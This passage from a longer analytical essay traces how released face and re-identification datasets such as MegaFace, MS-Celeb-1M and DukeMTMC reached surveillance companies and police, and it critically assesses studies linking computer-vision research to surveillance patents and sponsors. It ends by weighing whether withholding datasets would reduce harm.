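The photographs in MegaFace came from a collection of 100 million Flickr photos and videos that Yahoo, which then owned Flickr, released for research in 2014. Yahoo distributed links instead of the files, and a link was supposed to stop working if a user deleted a photo or made it private. Researchers at the University of Washington downloaded the photographs and distributed copies, so deleting an original no longer affected the copies.

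*How Photos of Your Kids Are Powering Surveillance Technology* (2019), the New York Times report on MegaFace, traced some of the photographs to the people who posted them. A mother in Evanston, Illinois, had uploaded pictures of her two children in 2005 and mostly forgotten the account. One of the children, by then 19, told the newspaper that the researchers should have asked first. The dataset's many photographs of children were useful to the Washington team because face-recognition systems tended to do poorly on young people.

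Unlike Duke, the University of Washington had records of who wanted the data. Anyone who wanted MegaFace had to request it and agree to non-commercial research and educational use. As the university is a public institution, the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill was able to get the records through a public-records request. They contain thousands of entries, and *MegaFace Dataset* picks out a number of them:

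- police: the Turkish police, the Danish National Police and Europol, the European Union's police agency
- defence and intelligence: Northrop Grumman, a US defence contractor; In-Q-Tel, the investment arm of the CIA; IARPA; a Romanian military academy; and StilSoft, a contractor to Russian security agencies
- surveillance and face-recognition companies: Hikvision, Megvii, SenseTime, SenseNets, and Hoan Ton-That, the chief executive of Clearview AI
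- general technology companies: Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance

Most of these requests probably succeeded, because the New York Times got access within a minute of asking in 2019. It is unknown what the police forces did next. They may have trained a system, checked a supplier's accuracy claims, or only looked at a few pictures. In *Origins and Endpoints*, Harvey writes that the records revealed "use" by the Turkish and Danish police. But a download request doesn't establish use, so the evidence for these police forces remains at the weakest level.

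Over 100 organisations, including Google, Tencent, SenseTime and NtechLab, tested their algorithms on the data in the university's MegaFace Challenge in 2015 and 2016. People have used technology from NtechLab, a Russian company, to expose pornography actors and identify strangers on the subway. NtechLab told the New York Times that it had deleted MegaFace after the challenge and had never trained "the main build" of its algorithm on the images. SenseTime said its researchers had used the data only for academic purposes.

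Outsiders cannot check either statement. Even if both are true, suppliers' research teams still tested on the data. Harvey argues in *Microsoft Celeb* (2021) that testing is not so separate from training, since developers adjust a system in response to its test results. This is right about validation images, which developers use to choose settings, but less convincing for a single final test after which nobody changes the system.

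### Brainwash and MS-Celeb-1M

The Brainwash stills come from three days in October and November 2014, when a Stanford researcher saved a picture from the café's webcam every 100 seconds with the help of Angelcam, a webcam company. Harvey's *Brainwash Dataset* (2021) found few users. Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology, which answers to the country's top military body, used the images in two papers in 2016 and 2017 on detecting objects more accurately. In 2018, a research team at Megvii, which supplies surveillance technology, used them to check whether a head detector trained on the company's own crowd pictures also worked on other images.

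Stanford removed the Brainwash dataset in June 2019. Around the same time, the two military papers stopped appearing as citations of it in Semantic Scholar, the search engine Harvey uses for citation data. Anyone repeating the search later would have missed the dataset's two best-known users. Harvey calls the disappearance censorship, but it could have had a more ordinary cause.

MS-Celeb-1M had far more users. Its "celebrities" were often people whose work requires an online presence. A keyword search of their Wikipedia biographies found 798 journalists, with 69,219 pictures between them. Microsoft also published the names of another 900,000 people without pictures. Researchers at SenseTime's joint laboratory with the Chinese University of Hong Kong used that list to search the web and collected about seven million more photographs of 285,000 people.

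Staff of Microsoft's Asian research laboratory and military researchers at the National University of Defense Technology wrote a paper that used MS-Celeb-1M images to work out the lighting in a scene from the highlights on people's faces. Harvey sees a possible application in 3D face recognition. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the New America think tank, told the Financial Times in April 2019 that the collaboration raised "red flags", given the technology, the affiliations and what was happening in Xinjiang. The method doesn't identify anybody, so the affiliation is the more troubling part. This is a use of the dataset in a paper, and it is unusually well documented because Microsoft, the dataset's owner, took part.

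Research teams at the suppliers SenseTime, Megvii, Huawei, Hitachi and Canon also used the dataset. When the Financial Times reported its deletion in June 2019, Microsoft said the site had been meant for academic purposes, according to Biometric Update's *MS Celeb and other facial biometrics datasets taken down*.

A 2018 paper shows that Huawei trained on MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset that includes many journalists. In 2021 IPVM, a firm that researches the surveillance industry, found documents about a Chinese system for tracking foreign journalists, which Neusoft and Huawei were building. Nothing connects the 2018 paper with that system, though Harvey reports the two together, which can suggest a link. Even if Huawei had used the dataset to train the system, the authorities would still have to enrol each journalist in its gallery.

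### Products trained or tested on released data

Most evidence about products comes from the companies themselves. Dahua, a Chinese manufacturer of surveillance cameras, announced in July 2019 that its re-identification technology had set records on three public datasets, including the re-identification version of DukeMTMC. Dahua (2019) added that the technology was already in its cameras and analysis servers. A year later, Dahua (2020) announced another record on DukeMTMC and said the technology was helping police in Hangzhou find lost children and elderly people. Both announcements came after Duke had withdrawn the footage.

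CloudWalk also announced high scores on DukeMTMC-reID and said its modules for detecting and tracking pedestrians were widely used in security and transport, according to Biometric Update's *CloudWalk re-identification technology extends facial biometric tracking with improved accuracy*. The article adds that CloudWalk has had a role in surveillance systems in Xinjiang.

These announcements come close to showing use in a product but don't prove it. Companies usually enter a benchmark with a model trained on that benchmark's own training images, and the model in a camera can be a different one, trained on the company's private footage. "The technology" may mean the same weights in both places or only the same design. DukeMTMC certainly helped Dahua and CloudWalk measure and advertise their systems, but it is still unproven that any camera on sale contains a model trained on its images of the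 students.

NVIDIA's *ReIdentificationNet* documents a re-identification model that the company trained on 907 identities. Of these, 751 are people from Market-1501, which was recorded by six cameras on a campus, according to *DukeMTMC4ReID*. The other 156 come from a 2023 tracking competition, and all but eight of them are computer-generated. The campus cameras therefore recorded 751 of the 759 real people whose images trained the model. NVIDIA distributes the model for others to build on, so the dataset has been used in a product. The documentation doesn't identify who has deployed the model or whom they have followed with it.

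The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a second product case to light in January 2021, when it published a complaint, *In the Matter of Everalbum, Inc*, against the company behind the photo-storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had combined millions of faces from its users' photos with faces from "publicly available datasets" to train recognition systems, and had done so four times between September 2017 and August 2019. Everalbum discarded the first two systems after testing and submitted the third to NIST for comparison with competitors. It used the fourth in the app and in Paravision, a brand that sells face recognition to businesses for security, access control and payments. Everalbum settled, and the FTC finalized the settlement in May 2021.

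According to the FTC, faces from released datasets helped train a commercial face-recognition product. The complaint doesn't name the datasets, so it is unclear whether MegaFace or MS-Celeb-1M was among them. The case was about misleading the app's users, not about the public data, and the detail about datasets came out only because the agency was investigating how the company had used users' photographs.

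### Products used on identified people

No published case from 2020 to 2026 appears to connect a named public dataset to a specific product, and that product to a specific person identified using it. Two cases come close, but each lacks one of these connections.

The first is Clearview AI, whose chief executive had requested MegaFace. In 2019, a law firm for the company sent the Atlanta police a flyer claiming 98.6% accuracy in a test of a million faces, compared with 83.3% for Tencent and 70.4% for Google. BuzzFeed News obtained the flyer and found no Clearview entry in the public MegaFace results. A MegaFace representative said that a company could download the data and run the test itself, and that nobody at MegaFace had validated the figure. Another article, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, says the claim was based on the MegaFace benchmark.

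Atlanta's police signed up that September. The flyer may have had little to do with it, because Clearview charged $6,000 for three one-year licences, while the other bidders wanted $42,000 for one system and $75,000 a year for another. Police elsewhere used Clearview on particular people. According to one Clearview marketing email, a search with a picture from a sex worker's advertisement led to her social-media accounts and then to the arrest of an alleged pimp. Clearview's accounts need some caution, though, since the New York police denied that the company had played any part in three cases it had boasted about.

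BuzzFeed News reports that Clearview trained its system on photographs it had scraped from Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and other sites. Clearview seems to have used MegaFace to get an impressive number for a sales pitch. That matters, but it is not the same as using MegaFace to train the system that found the woman's accounts.

The other case is a murder investigation in Australia. Detectives from Queensland used SeeQuestor's system to go through 21,000 hours of video after the killing of a 12-year-old. The software processed the footage in 30 hours and helped to solve the murder, according to Queen Mary University of London's *New technology helps re-identify people in videos*. SeeQuestor helped to pay for QMUL-SurvFace. It also licenses Vision Semantics' software, according to the trade magazine Professional Security. Vision Semantics, the British company in the DukeMTMC table, grew out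 of Queen Mary, and its chief scientist, Shaogang Gong, is one of the creators of QMUL-SurvFace.

Here the same small group of people worked on the released data, the product and its use by the police. But the software came out in October 2016, a month after the paper that introduced DukeMTMC and two years before the Vision Semantics paper that used it, so the first version can hardly have drawn much on the footage of the Duke students. Neither the university nor the magazine says what later versions were trained on. It is also unclear whether the software picked out a suspect. According to Professional Security, the detectives wanted the footage mainly to corroborate what witnesses had told them.

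## Links from vision papers to surveillance patents and companies

The Queensland murder case and the Clearview flyer are single cases, so they can't show whether links between vision research and surveillance are rare or routine. Several groups have tried to measure the field as a whole by counting patents that cite vision papers, papers on tasks useful for watching people, or companies that sponsor vision conferences. Their main figures range from about 6% to 90%, mostly because each group counted something different.

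### From conference papers to patents

*The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) traces computer-vision papers to patents. *Nature* published a later version of this preprint in June 2025 as *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*.

The papers came from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), the field's most influential conference, and covered 1990 to 2020. The researchers used an existing database that matches patents with the research articles they cite to link more than 19,000 papers to more than 23,000 patents. They then read a small sample closely and ran a word search on the rest.

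For the close reading, a team of six took a random sample of 100 pairs from 2010 onwards, each made up of a paper and a patent that cited it. For each document, they recorded the most specific kind of human data the technology extracts. Half of the documents had more than one annotator, and the team settled disagreements by discussion.

| Most specific target | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts, mostly faces | 35% | 27% |
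| Whole bodies, such as people walking or shopping | 36% | 38% |
| Human spaces, such as homes, offices and roads | 18% | 16% |
| Other traces of people, such as their preferences or location | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified "images", "objects" and the like | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human data | 1% | 1% |

The first four rows add up to 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents. Nature Asia's press release for the published version, *コンピューターサイエンス:コンピュータービジョンの研究が監視技術にどのように活用されているか* (2025), gives the same figures. The preprint sometimes gives 90% for papers and patents together, but its counts come to 176 of 200 documents, or 88%. The team also looked for technologies that leave the data entirely under the control of the person described, for instance on a private server, but found none.

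The researchers could not read all 23,000 patents that way, so they listed 57 words and phrases that they took to indicate surveillance. The list includes "facial recognition", "prison" and "military", but also "pedestrian", "street" and "friend". They classed any patent containing any of these terms as a surveillance patent, and counted a paper as used in surveillance if any such patent cited it. The published version, as quoted by the Indian news agency PTI, uses the more accurate term "surveillance-enabling patents".

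In the preprint, the share of patent-cited papers that were cited by at least one surveillance patent rose from 50% in the 1990s to 79% in the 2010s. The 2010s figure covers papers only up to 2017, because later ones had too little time to be cited in patents. Nature Asia confirms a fivefold rise in the number of papers cited by surveillance patents but doesn't give these percentages.

Most of the fivefold rise reflects a growing field whose papers attract more patents, and a smaller part reflects a change in what the patents are about. By the preprint's numbers, patents cited 664 papers from the 1990s and 2,327 from the 2010s, a 3.5-fold increase. The share of these papers cited by surveillance patents grew about 1.6-fold. Together, these changes raised the number of papers cited by surveillance patents 5.5-fold, from about 330 to about 1,840.

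Kalluri and colleagues also asked whether a few institutions were responsible for the links to surveillance. They looked at every institution, country and subfield with at least ten papers that patents cite. In 74% of the institutions, 83% of the countries and 69% of the subfields, surveillance patents cited most of those papers. Trinity College Dublin reported that Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT had the highest totals. The study counted papers, so a large laboratory can top the list just by publishing a lot, but PTI reported it as a ranking of who produces the most surveillance technology.

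### People as "objects"

The team noticed that documents in the sample often call people "objects". One patent refers to "objects such as people and vehicles", and one paper explicitly uses the word for human body parts as well as for the things people handle. Another paper, on classifying objects, never mentions humans in its text, but its first figure lists "person", "people" and "person sitting" among the classes in tiny type.

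Pratyusha Ria Kalluri argued in 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings* that the use of "object" for people was deliberate. Patent lawyers had told the team about an effort to establish in law that the word can mean a human. Myra Cheng, who also worked on the study, said the word makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences for people.

There is also a plainer explanation for calling people "objects". A programmer who uses the same code to find dogs, cars and people needs one word for all of them. Carlo Tomasi used "objects" in this sense when he defended the Duke footage. Whatever the motive, a reader who searches the literature for work on people will miss some of it because of this usage.

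It is less clear that the habit of calling people "objects" has grown. Abeba Birhane, another member of the team, said in the statement from Trinity College Dublin that the field's language had "increasingly adapted to obfuscate" surveillance. But the preprint includes only quotations, with no count of how often documents use "object" for people in any decade. Its one comparison of language over time, which covers paper titles, suggests instead that titles have become more open about people. Words such as "shape", "edge" and "surfaces" were typical of the 1990s, while "action" and "person" were typical of the 2010s.

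### How much depends on the definition

Kalluri and colleagues define surveillance as gathering, extracting or attending to data that can be connected to other people. This broad definition includes much that few people would ordinarily call surveillance. For example, a program that labels the furniture in a photograph of an office falls under "human spaces", a fingerprint sensor that unlocks a phone for its owner falls under "body parts", and a car that brakes for pedestrians falls under "bodies".

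The main result holds even when human spaces, such as homes and roads, and other traces are excluded. The remaining 71% of the papers and 65% of the patents extract data about bodies or body parts.

The preprint doesn't count documents by use, so the share that involves surveillance in the narrow sense, by police, soldiers or guards, could be large or small. The researchers did look at what each document proposed to do with the data, and they give examples of what they call "hard control", such as a patent that mentions automated patrols of the US borders with Canada and Mexico. But documents, especially papers, often didn't state a purpose.

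The team has two answers to the charge that the definition is too broad. The first comes from surveillance studies, the academic field that examines monitoring and power. Scholars in the field hold that people censor themselves when they might be watched, so technology that makes watching possible matters even if no one is watching. Luca Soldaini gave the second answer to 404 Media, using the example of self-driving cars. A car that detects pedestrians collects pictures of them without their consent, and police have asked for such footage as evidence.

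Soldaini's example is good, but it is mostly about keeping the footage. Police can request recordings from any car that keeps them, whether or not its software detects pedestrians, but they can get nothing from a car that deletes them. The detection method can therefore be separated from the surveillance, unlike in a system that checks faces against a watch list.

Kalluri and colleagues also argue that their findings can't be put down to bad actors misusing innocent work, because the uses are "self-reported" in the papers and patents. That is a strong defence where a paper advertises security monitoring. In many other cases, though, the document only reports that the method works on images of people or streets, and it is Kalluri and colleagues who call this surveillance.

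### How reliable the word search is

The 79% figure depends entirely on the word list, and several of the listed words have other common meanings. "Hand" appears in "on the other hand", "face" can be the side of a cube, and "office" appears in "patent office". To address this, the researchers read ten randomly chosen patents containing each word and removed unreliable words such as "store", which usually referred to computer memory.

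Ten patents is a small test, because if a word is misleading in one patent out of ten, there is a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) that ten random patents will include no misleading ones. Small error rates can add up across 57 entries when any one of them is enough. The preprint also doesn't compare the word search with the team's own reading of the 100 sampled patents, which would have shown how often the two agree.

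The list also appears to miss many relevant patents. It flagged a little over 11,000 of the 23,000 patents, or about half, while the close reading found human data in 86% of its sample. The two groups aren't directly comparable, because the sample starts with papers from 2010. For a few patents, the software could search only the abstract. The researchers conclude that their count is a lower bound, but that would follow only if all the errors were omissions, and some are false alarms.

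Counting papers rather than patents raises the percentage. If each patent had a 50% chance of containing a listed word, a paper cited by one patent would have a 50% chance of counting as used in surveillance, and a paper cited by three would have an 88% chance. The real effect is weaker because patents that cite the same paper tend to resemble each other. Still, 79% of the papers can count as used in surveillance when only about half of the patents contain a listed word. If papers from the 2010s attracted more patents each than papers from the 1990s, part of the rise from 50% to 79% would have occurred without any change in subject.

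All of these percentages, including the 79%, also leave out papers that no patent cites, and the 100 papers in the close reading came from the cited papers. Papers that companies cite may well focus more on people than the rest do. The data therefore don't support 404 Media's report that the vast majority of computer-vision research leads to technology that surveils people.

In some subfields, most of the papers cited by patents were cited by at least one surveillance patent. Many of these subfields have no obvious connection with people, such as computer graphics and background subtraction, which separates moving things from a still scene. Kalluri and colleagues take this as evidence that the whole field contributes to surveillance. But a word list that wrongly labelled many patents as surveillance would produce the same even spread across subfields. Both explanations are probably partly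 right, since background subtraction is useful for fixed cameras.

### What a patent citation can show

In a manual check, over 99% of the citation links in the database were correct, and the database contained about 78% of the citations it should have. Because about 22% are missing, the study probably undercounts the papers with a surveillance patent. Better coverage wouldn't settle what a citation means, which is a harder problem.

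An inventor may cite a paper because the invention uses its method, to give general background, or to explain how the invention differs. Some references come from other people. Supracite's *Flock Safety* (2026), a draft analysis of patents from an American company that makes roadside cameras, describes an outsider who submitted six drone patents to the examiner. The preprint describes patents as having "used" the papers they cite, which assumes that each invention uses the cited paper's method.

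A patent doesn't show that anyone built the system either. One of the Flock patents describes a hypothetical investigation that includes matching faces, but the company says its search tool works without facial recognition, and Supracite points out that the patent doesn't prove deployment. Companies patent things they never sell and keep some of what they do sell secret, so a count of patents can overstate or understate how much surveillance is in use.

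The study provides even less direct evidence about datasets. It analyzes papers, and most vision papers introduce a method rather than a dataset. A patent that cites a paper on sharper images provides no evidence about whose photographs the inventors used for training. The corpus also lacks the papers that introduced MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, because those appeared at the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) and one of its workshops. Harvey's method of reading citing papers one by one is slow, but it provides evidence of dataset use that 23,000 automatically matched patents can't.

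The study is good evidence that vision research routinely produces technology for processing images of people, and that companies patent in the same areas. It provides only weak evidence of how much any paper contributed to a working surveillance system, and no direct evidence of whether releasing a dataset contributed to one.

Published reaction has been favorable. In an accompanying *Nature* commentary, quoted by Nature Asia, Jathan Sadowski agreed that the results reveal "an intimate relationship" between academic research and surveillance by the military, police and companies. Nobody seems to have published a detailed critique of the method.

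### A narrower count

*Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations* (Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham, 2022), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated that about 14,000 of 260,000 vision papers from 2015 to 2019, or 5.5%, were about visual surveillance. That is far lower than the figure in the *Nature* paper, published three years later.

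They trained a language model to pick out the task a paper addresses from its title and abstract. They then looked through the most common and fastest-growing tasks and chose six that are useful for watching people:

- recognising faces
- re-identifying people across cameras
- recognising actions, such as running
- recognising emotions
- counting crowds
- detecting attempts to fool a face-recognition system, for instance with a mask

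The researchers counted a paper if the model found one of 39 terms for these tasks. They left out vehicle tracking, and methods such as removing noise from images, which are as useful for ordinary photographs as for security footage. They also left out general phrases such as "video surveillance", but including them would have raised the share only to just under 7%.

This count is also imprecise. The search terms for face recognition include face detection, which only finds faces, and those for re-identification include person detection. Some of the papers are probably about tagging friends in photographs. The search covered only work in English and did not include classified research or unpublished company research.

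The 5.5% and 90% figures are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Acharya and colleagues measured how many papers in the whole field are specifically about a task suited to watching people. Kalluri and colleagues looked only at papers cited by patents and measured how many describe methods that work on people or the places where they live. A patent-cited paper on detecting objects of every kind, tested partly on pedestrians, would count toward the second figure but not the first. In 2019, roughly half of vision papers included general-purpose tasks like this.

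Which figure is more useful depends partly on how much such general work helps surveillance. Acharya and colleagues offer evidence against relying on their own number. They describe the most-cited re-identification paper of 2019, in which Chinese researchers reached high accuracy on Market-1501, a dataset NVIDIA later used for its product. The biggest gains came from general tricks for training neural networks, not from methods specific to following people. A count of surveillance papers would miss the research that produced those tricks.

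The 5.5% figure is still the better measure of what vision researchers mostly work on. It stayed fairly stable from 2015 to 2019, although the number of papers grew fast. Within that total, re-identification was an exception, growing from 150 papers in 2015 to almost 600 in 2019.

Chinese institutions produced 56% of the re-identification papers over those five years, but accounted for a smaller share of the Duke citations, 47.8%. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, since the Georgetown count divides credit for international papers and DukeMTMC was also used for tracking, but there is no sign in them that Chinese researchers favoured the Duke footage over other data. Chinese vision researchers also weren't unusually focused on surveillance tasks, which made up 6% of their papers in 2019, compared with 4% in the United States and the European Union and 7% to 8% in India, Southeast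 Asia and the Middle East.

### The companies that sponsor the conferences

A third approach examines conference sponsors rather than papers. In *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, Garcia and Katirai (2026) collected the sponsors of the three main vision conferences, CVPR, ECCV and the International Conference on Computer Vision, from 2004 to 2024. They found sponsor lists for 36 of the 42 meetings. After merging duplicates and removing universities, publishers and other bodies that don't work on vision technology, they had 469 companies and research institutes.

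They read each sponsor's website for advertised military or surveillance uses and, if that turned up nothing, searched the web for the sponsor's name together with "military", "defence" and "surveillance". They also compared the sponsors' names with six public databases of arms makers and surveillance suppliers. They counted a sponsor with both military and surveillance ties as military.

By this method, 136 sponsors (29%) had military ties and another 70 (15%) had surveillance ties, for a total of 206 (44%). They include the weapons makers Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, and the US National Security Agency gave money directly. For about a third of the 206, the evidence came only from sources other than the sponsor's own website.

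The 44% figure describes companies, not research. One documented contract is enough for a company to be counted, so a conglomerate with a small defence division counts the same as a firm that makes only missiles. The contract needn't involve computer vision or anything the company learned at the conference. The figure also has no comparison group. Large technology companies often sell to governments, so a similar search on the sponsors of a database conference might also produce a figure close to 44%.

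The study is just as likely to have missed ties as to have wrongly reported them, because companies can keep contracts quiet and the searches favoured sources in English. It found ties for 51% of American sponsors and 41% of Chinese ones, but this gap may partly reflect the difficulty of finding documents about Chinese firms in English. One person did most of the labelling, and a second reviewed only the surveillance labels.

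Garcia and Katirai also sorted sponsors by industry. Ties were most common among face-recognition companies, at 83%. Companies that collect and label data followed at 79%, mainly because of their contracts with defence and police agencies. This second result is the most relevant to datasets, since these companies turn raw pictures into training material. Both groups may be tiny, however, since five companies out of six would give 83% and eleven out of fourteen would give 79%.

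One of their case studies looks at a competition that an ECCV workshop ran in 2020 to make face verification less biased by gender and skin colour. It drew 151 participants and more than 1,800 entries. AnyVision, an Israeli face-recognition company now called Oosto, funded one prize of €1,000 and two of €500, and its staff labelled the dataset's images. The company's main customers include the Israeli authorities, and its systems are used in the occupied Palestinian territories.

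Face recognition tends to make more mistakes with people who aren't white, so a company that sells it for monitoring Arab communities has a commercial reason to want the bias fixed. Garcia and Katirai conclude that even work on fairness can serve surveillance. They don't show that AnyVision used any competition entry in a product, but the company helped make the dataset and paid for people to compete on it, a much closer connection than a citation in a patent.

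## Whether withholding a dataset would reduce surveillance

Citations, patents and sponsorships show that surveillance companies draw on vision research. They can't show what those companies would have done if a particular dataset had never come out. AnyVision would still have wanted to recognise faces of every skin colour, and it might simply have paid for pictures elsewhere. The case for withholding a dataset rests on four premises:

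1. Developers of surveillance systems use public datasets.
2. Without these datasets, the developers would be slower, build worse systems or be fewer in number.
3. That delay or reduction would spare people real harm.
4. The benefit is greater than what research would lose.

The withdrawals of 2019 are a poor test of this argument, because copies stayed in circulation and Dahua was still announcing records on the Duke data in 2020. If only one laboratory keeps its pictures private, developers can switch to another laboratory's. In a talk covered in Biometric Update's *Datasets driving facial recognition development fueled by data privacy violations*, Harvey said that plans for CVPR 2019 had relied on the Duke footage, and that re-identification data from China replaced it when its legal position became doubtful. A refusal by the whole field would be harder to get around, but no single dataset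 maker can bring that about.

### Whether developers rely on public data

Suppliers' research teams used the released datasets, but the companies may train the products they sell on private images. The patents that Kalluri and colleagues counted don't show whether they do.

Public data have at least been good enough for a supplier with no private photographs to build a competitive product. *WebFace260M* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a collection of 260 million web images of four million people, and a cleaner set made from it called WebFace42M. Seven of the eleven researchers worked at XForwardAI, a company in Beijing. The team's model, trained on WebFace42M, came third among 430 entries in NIST's face-recognition test, where companies can enter systems trained on any data they own.

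Nearly 400 research groups applied for access to the dataset after the first version of the paper appeared. Nobody seems to have counted how many suppliers sell systems trained on this or any other public dataset, and a supplier that starts from a pre-trained model has little reason to mention the images it was trained on. The premise is well supported for research and plausible for products.

### What large firms and states already have

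The main objection to the second premise is that the most powerful developers don't need anyone else's dataset. The table gives dataset sizes listed by Zhu and colleagues.

| Training set | Availability | People | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2015 | Private | 10 million | 500 million |
| Google, 2015 | Private | 8 million | 200 million |
| MS-Celeb-1M, 2016 | Public | 100,000 | 10 million |
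| MegaFace, 2017 | Public | 672,000 | 4.7 million |
| WebFace260M, 2021 | Public, on application | 4 million | 260 million |
| WebFace42M, 2021 | Public, on application | 2 million | 42 million |

When MS-Celeb-1M came out, Google already had pictures of 80 times as many people, so withholding the dataset would have done little to hinder Google. Five years later, the public dataset WebFace260M made the gap with private datasets look much smaller, although many of its labels are wrong. The figures for private datasets are more than ten years old, and the companies may have far larger datasets by now.

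A larger dataset also gives less of an advantage than its size suggests. *Deep learning and face recognition* (2019), a review, cites Google's finding that the networks of the time improved with up to tens of millions of images and then levelled off. But below that level, more data help a lot. Zhu and colleagues trained the same kind of network on a cleaned MS-Celeb-1M and on the larger WebFace42M, and set the threshold to allow one false match in 100,000 comparisons. On their own test set, the network missed 9.88% of true matches when trained on MS-Celeb-1M and 2.98% when trained on WebFace42M, so a developer who could get only the smaller dataset would have missed about three times as many.

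Clearview AI is the usual example of a company that collects its own pictures. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI* puts its collection at more than 70 billion public images, up from 50 billion in 2024. US Customs and Border Protection bought access to the collection in February 2026, according to ID Tech Wire's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection signs Clearview AI deal for tactical targeting* (2026). Adding all of MegaFace's training pictures would enlarge the collection by less than 0.01%.

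But Clearview AI's billions of pictures are a gallery for its software to search, not a training set, and no research dataset could replace them. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that the company, in a dispute with the British data regulator, argues that an order to delete data could end its business. Police forces also have galleries of mugshots, and ministries have galleries of visa photographs. Withholding a research dataset leaves all of these galleries intact and can only affect how well software searches them.

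### Small suppliers, shared methods and legitimacy

Free datasets save money for small suppliers, which have neither Google's photographs nor Clearview's scraping operation. IMDb-Face, a public set of 1.7 million images of 59,000 people, took 50 annotators a month to clean. That expense might deter a start-up, but it would be negligible for an interior ministry.

The saving is shrinking because cleaning can be automated, as Zhu and colleagues did for WebFace42M. However, they took a million of the names they searched for from an earlier release, the MS-Celeb-1M list. Computer-generated faces may lower the cost further. Borsukiewicz and colleagues report that models trained on recent synthetic datasets match or beat those trained on the real photographs in CASIA-WebFace. Researchers could use synthetic datasets if nobody released real faces, but suppliers could use them too.

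Companies that have many private photographs can also benefit from a dataset's release, because they can use the methods others develop on it. For example, any company can train on its own photographs with ArcFace, which Deng and colleagues developed on MS-Celeb-1M. The survey *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) credits MS-Celeb-1M and similar public datasets with spurring rapid advances in the mid-2010s. But Facebook's DeepFace and Google's FaceNet appeared before MS-Celeb-1M and relied on private data. The field would have advanced without these public datasets, though probably with fewer people working on it.

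In the 1990s the American government wanted face recognition for security and paid for FERET, a dataset of face images, evidently believing that sharing data would speed up research. Raji and Fried count 8,126 citations of FERET, more than for any other dataset in their survey, and report that commercial systems began to appear by 2000. FERET is good evidence that a shared benchmark attracts effort to a problem. It also suggests that if academics stopped releasing face datasets, a government that wanted the technology could pay for one itself.

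Publication may also make a practice respectable. Harvey argues that LFW set an ethical precedent as well as a technical one, and that many later datasets followed it, even using the phrase "in the Wild" in their names. This is plausible but hard to measure, and a company willing to scrape billions of pictures from Facebook probably didn't need a university's example. A respected benchmark has a more concrete use in sales, as Clearview's flyer for the Atlanta police showed.

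The evidence suggests that withholding one more ordinary face dataset today would barely affect the large suppliers but would cause small ones some delay and expense. The effect could be greater for images that are hard to find elsewhere, such as footage with the same people labelled across eight cameras, although a company like Hikvision can film its own.

### Whether a delay or a worse system would help

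If withholding a dataset slows developers by a year or two and the same cameras then go up, the people who walk past them gain only that time. The usual reply is that governments can use the delay to make rules. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, restricted official use of face recognition in 2019, and it is easier to ban a system before the police have bought it. But legislators may not act during a delay, and many places with face recognition have passed no such law.

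Worse systems do not necessarily cause less harm. New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority dropped a trial after the software failed to identify anyone. In London, 96% of the identifications in eight police trials between 2016 and 2018 were wrong, according to figures that Raji and Fried cite, but the police kept using the technology. Poor accuracy limits surveillance if buyers drop the technology, as the transport authority did, but if they keep using it, as the London police did, the main effect is that officers stop more innocent people.

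A more accurate system helps a shopper who resembles a wanted man but harms a journalist whom the authorities want to follow. Harvey objects that more accurate and less biased systems still create a "power asymmetry" between those who search and those they search for. A delay in building any workable system is therefore easier to defend as a benefit than a higher error rate in systems already in use.

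### What research would lose

Researchers without private photographs depend on public ones, as the makers of MS-Celeb-1M argued. *Deep Face Recognition* (2018), a survey, reports that nobody could accurately reproduce or compare the early deep-learning results, because companies had produced them using private data. If all training data were private, the firms that sell face recognition would also be the main source of knowledge about how it works.

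Independent audits are the benefit of most direct value to the public. *Gender Shades* (Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, 2018) tested commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph and found that they did up to 30% worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. A follow-up audit in 2019 confirmed the disparities, and Raji and Fried report that NIST and academic groups found similar ones in face verification and identification.

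Auditing a product for disparities does not require a public training set. The auditor needs test photographs with known answers and a way to run the product on them. Buolamwini and Gebru made their own test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, which sorts people by skin type. NIST found disparities without releasing its photographs.

Closed testing has drawbacks. NIST accepted only one submission from each participant every four months, which Zhu and colleagues say kept researchers from testing freely. Outsiders also need their own images to check a company's claims about its product. After the 2019 audit found that Amazon's product performed poorly, the company retested it at a stricter threshold and claimed better results, although its police customers were using the much lower default.

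Keeping test pictures secret makes the results more trustworthy, because developers can't train on them by accident. *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) found that 47% of the LFW people it checked were also in a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026) looked in WebFace42M for people from IJB-C, a popular American test set. WebFace42M's makers said they had removed these people, but software flagged 14% of them as still present, and a manual check of a sample suggested the true figure was about 10%.

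Auditing a training set, by contrast, requires access to the pictures. Dai and colleagues could do their study only because they had obtained WebFace42M in December 2024. The website has since gone, so nobody else can get a copy there to repeat the work. An archive that let approved auditors run their code on the pictures without taking copies would have been enough for the study. The form that gave a journalist access to MegaFace within a minute would not provide this kind of control.

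Most auditing and much replication could therefore continue without open downloads, provided that some institution pays for the archive and approves critics as readily as supporters. Those who lost access would mainly be people whom no institution vouches for. The fourth premise is thus a fairly strong argument against putting faces on a public website, but a much weaker one against controlled access.

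Audits can also lead to the release of more datasets. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* describes IBM's 2019 Diversity in Faces dataset, a labelled set of a million faces, as a direct response to research on biased products. IBM had taken the pictures from Flickr without notifying the people who posted them.

### The people pictured and the people searched

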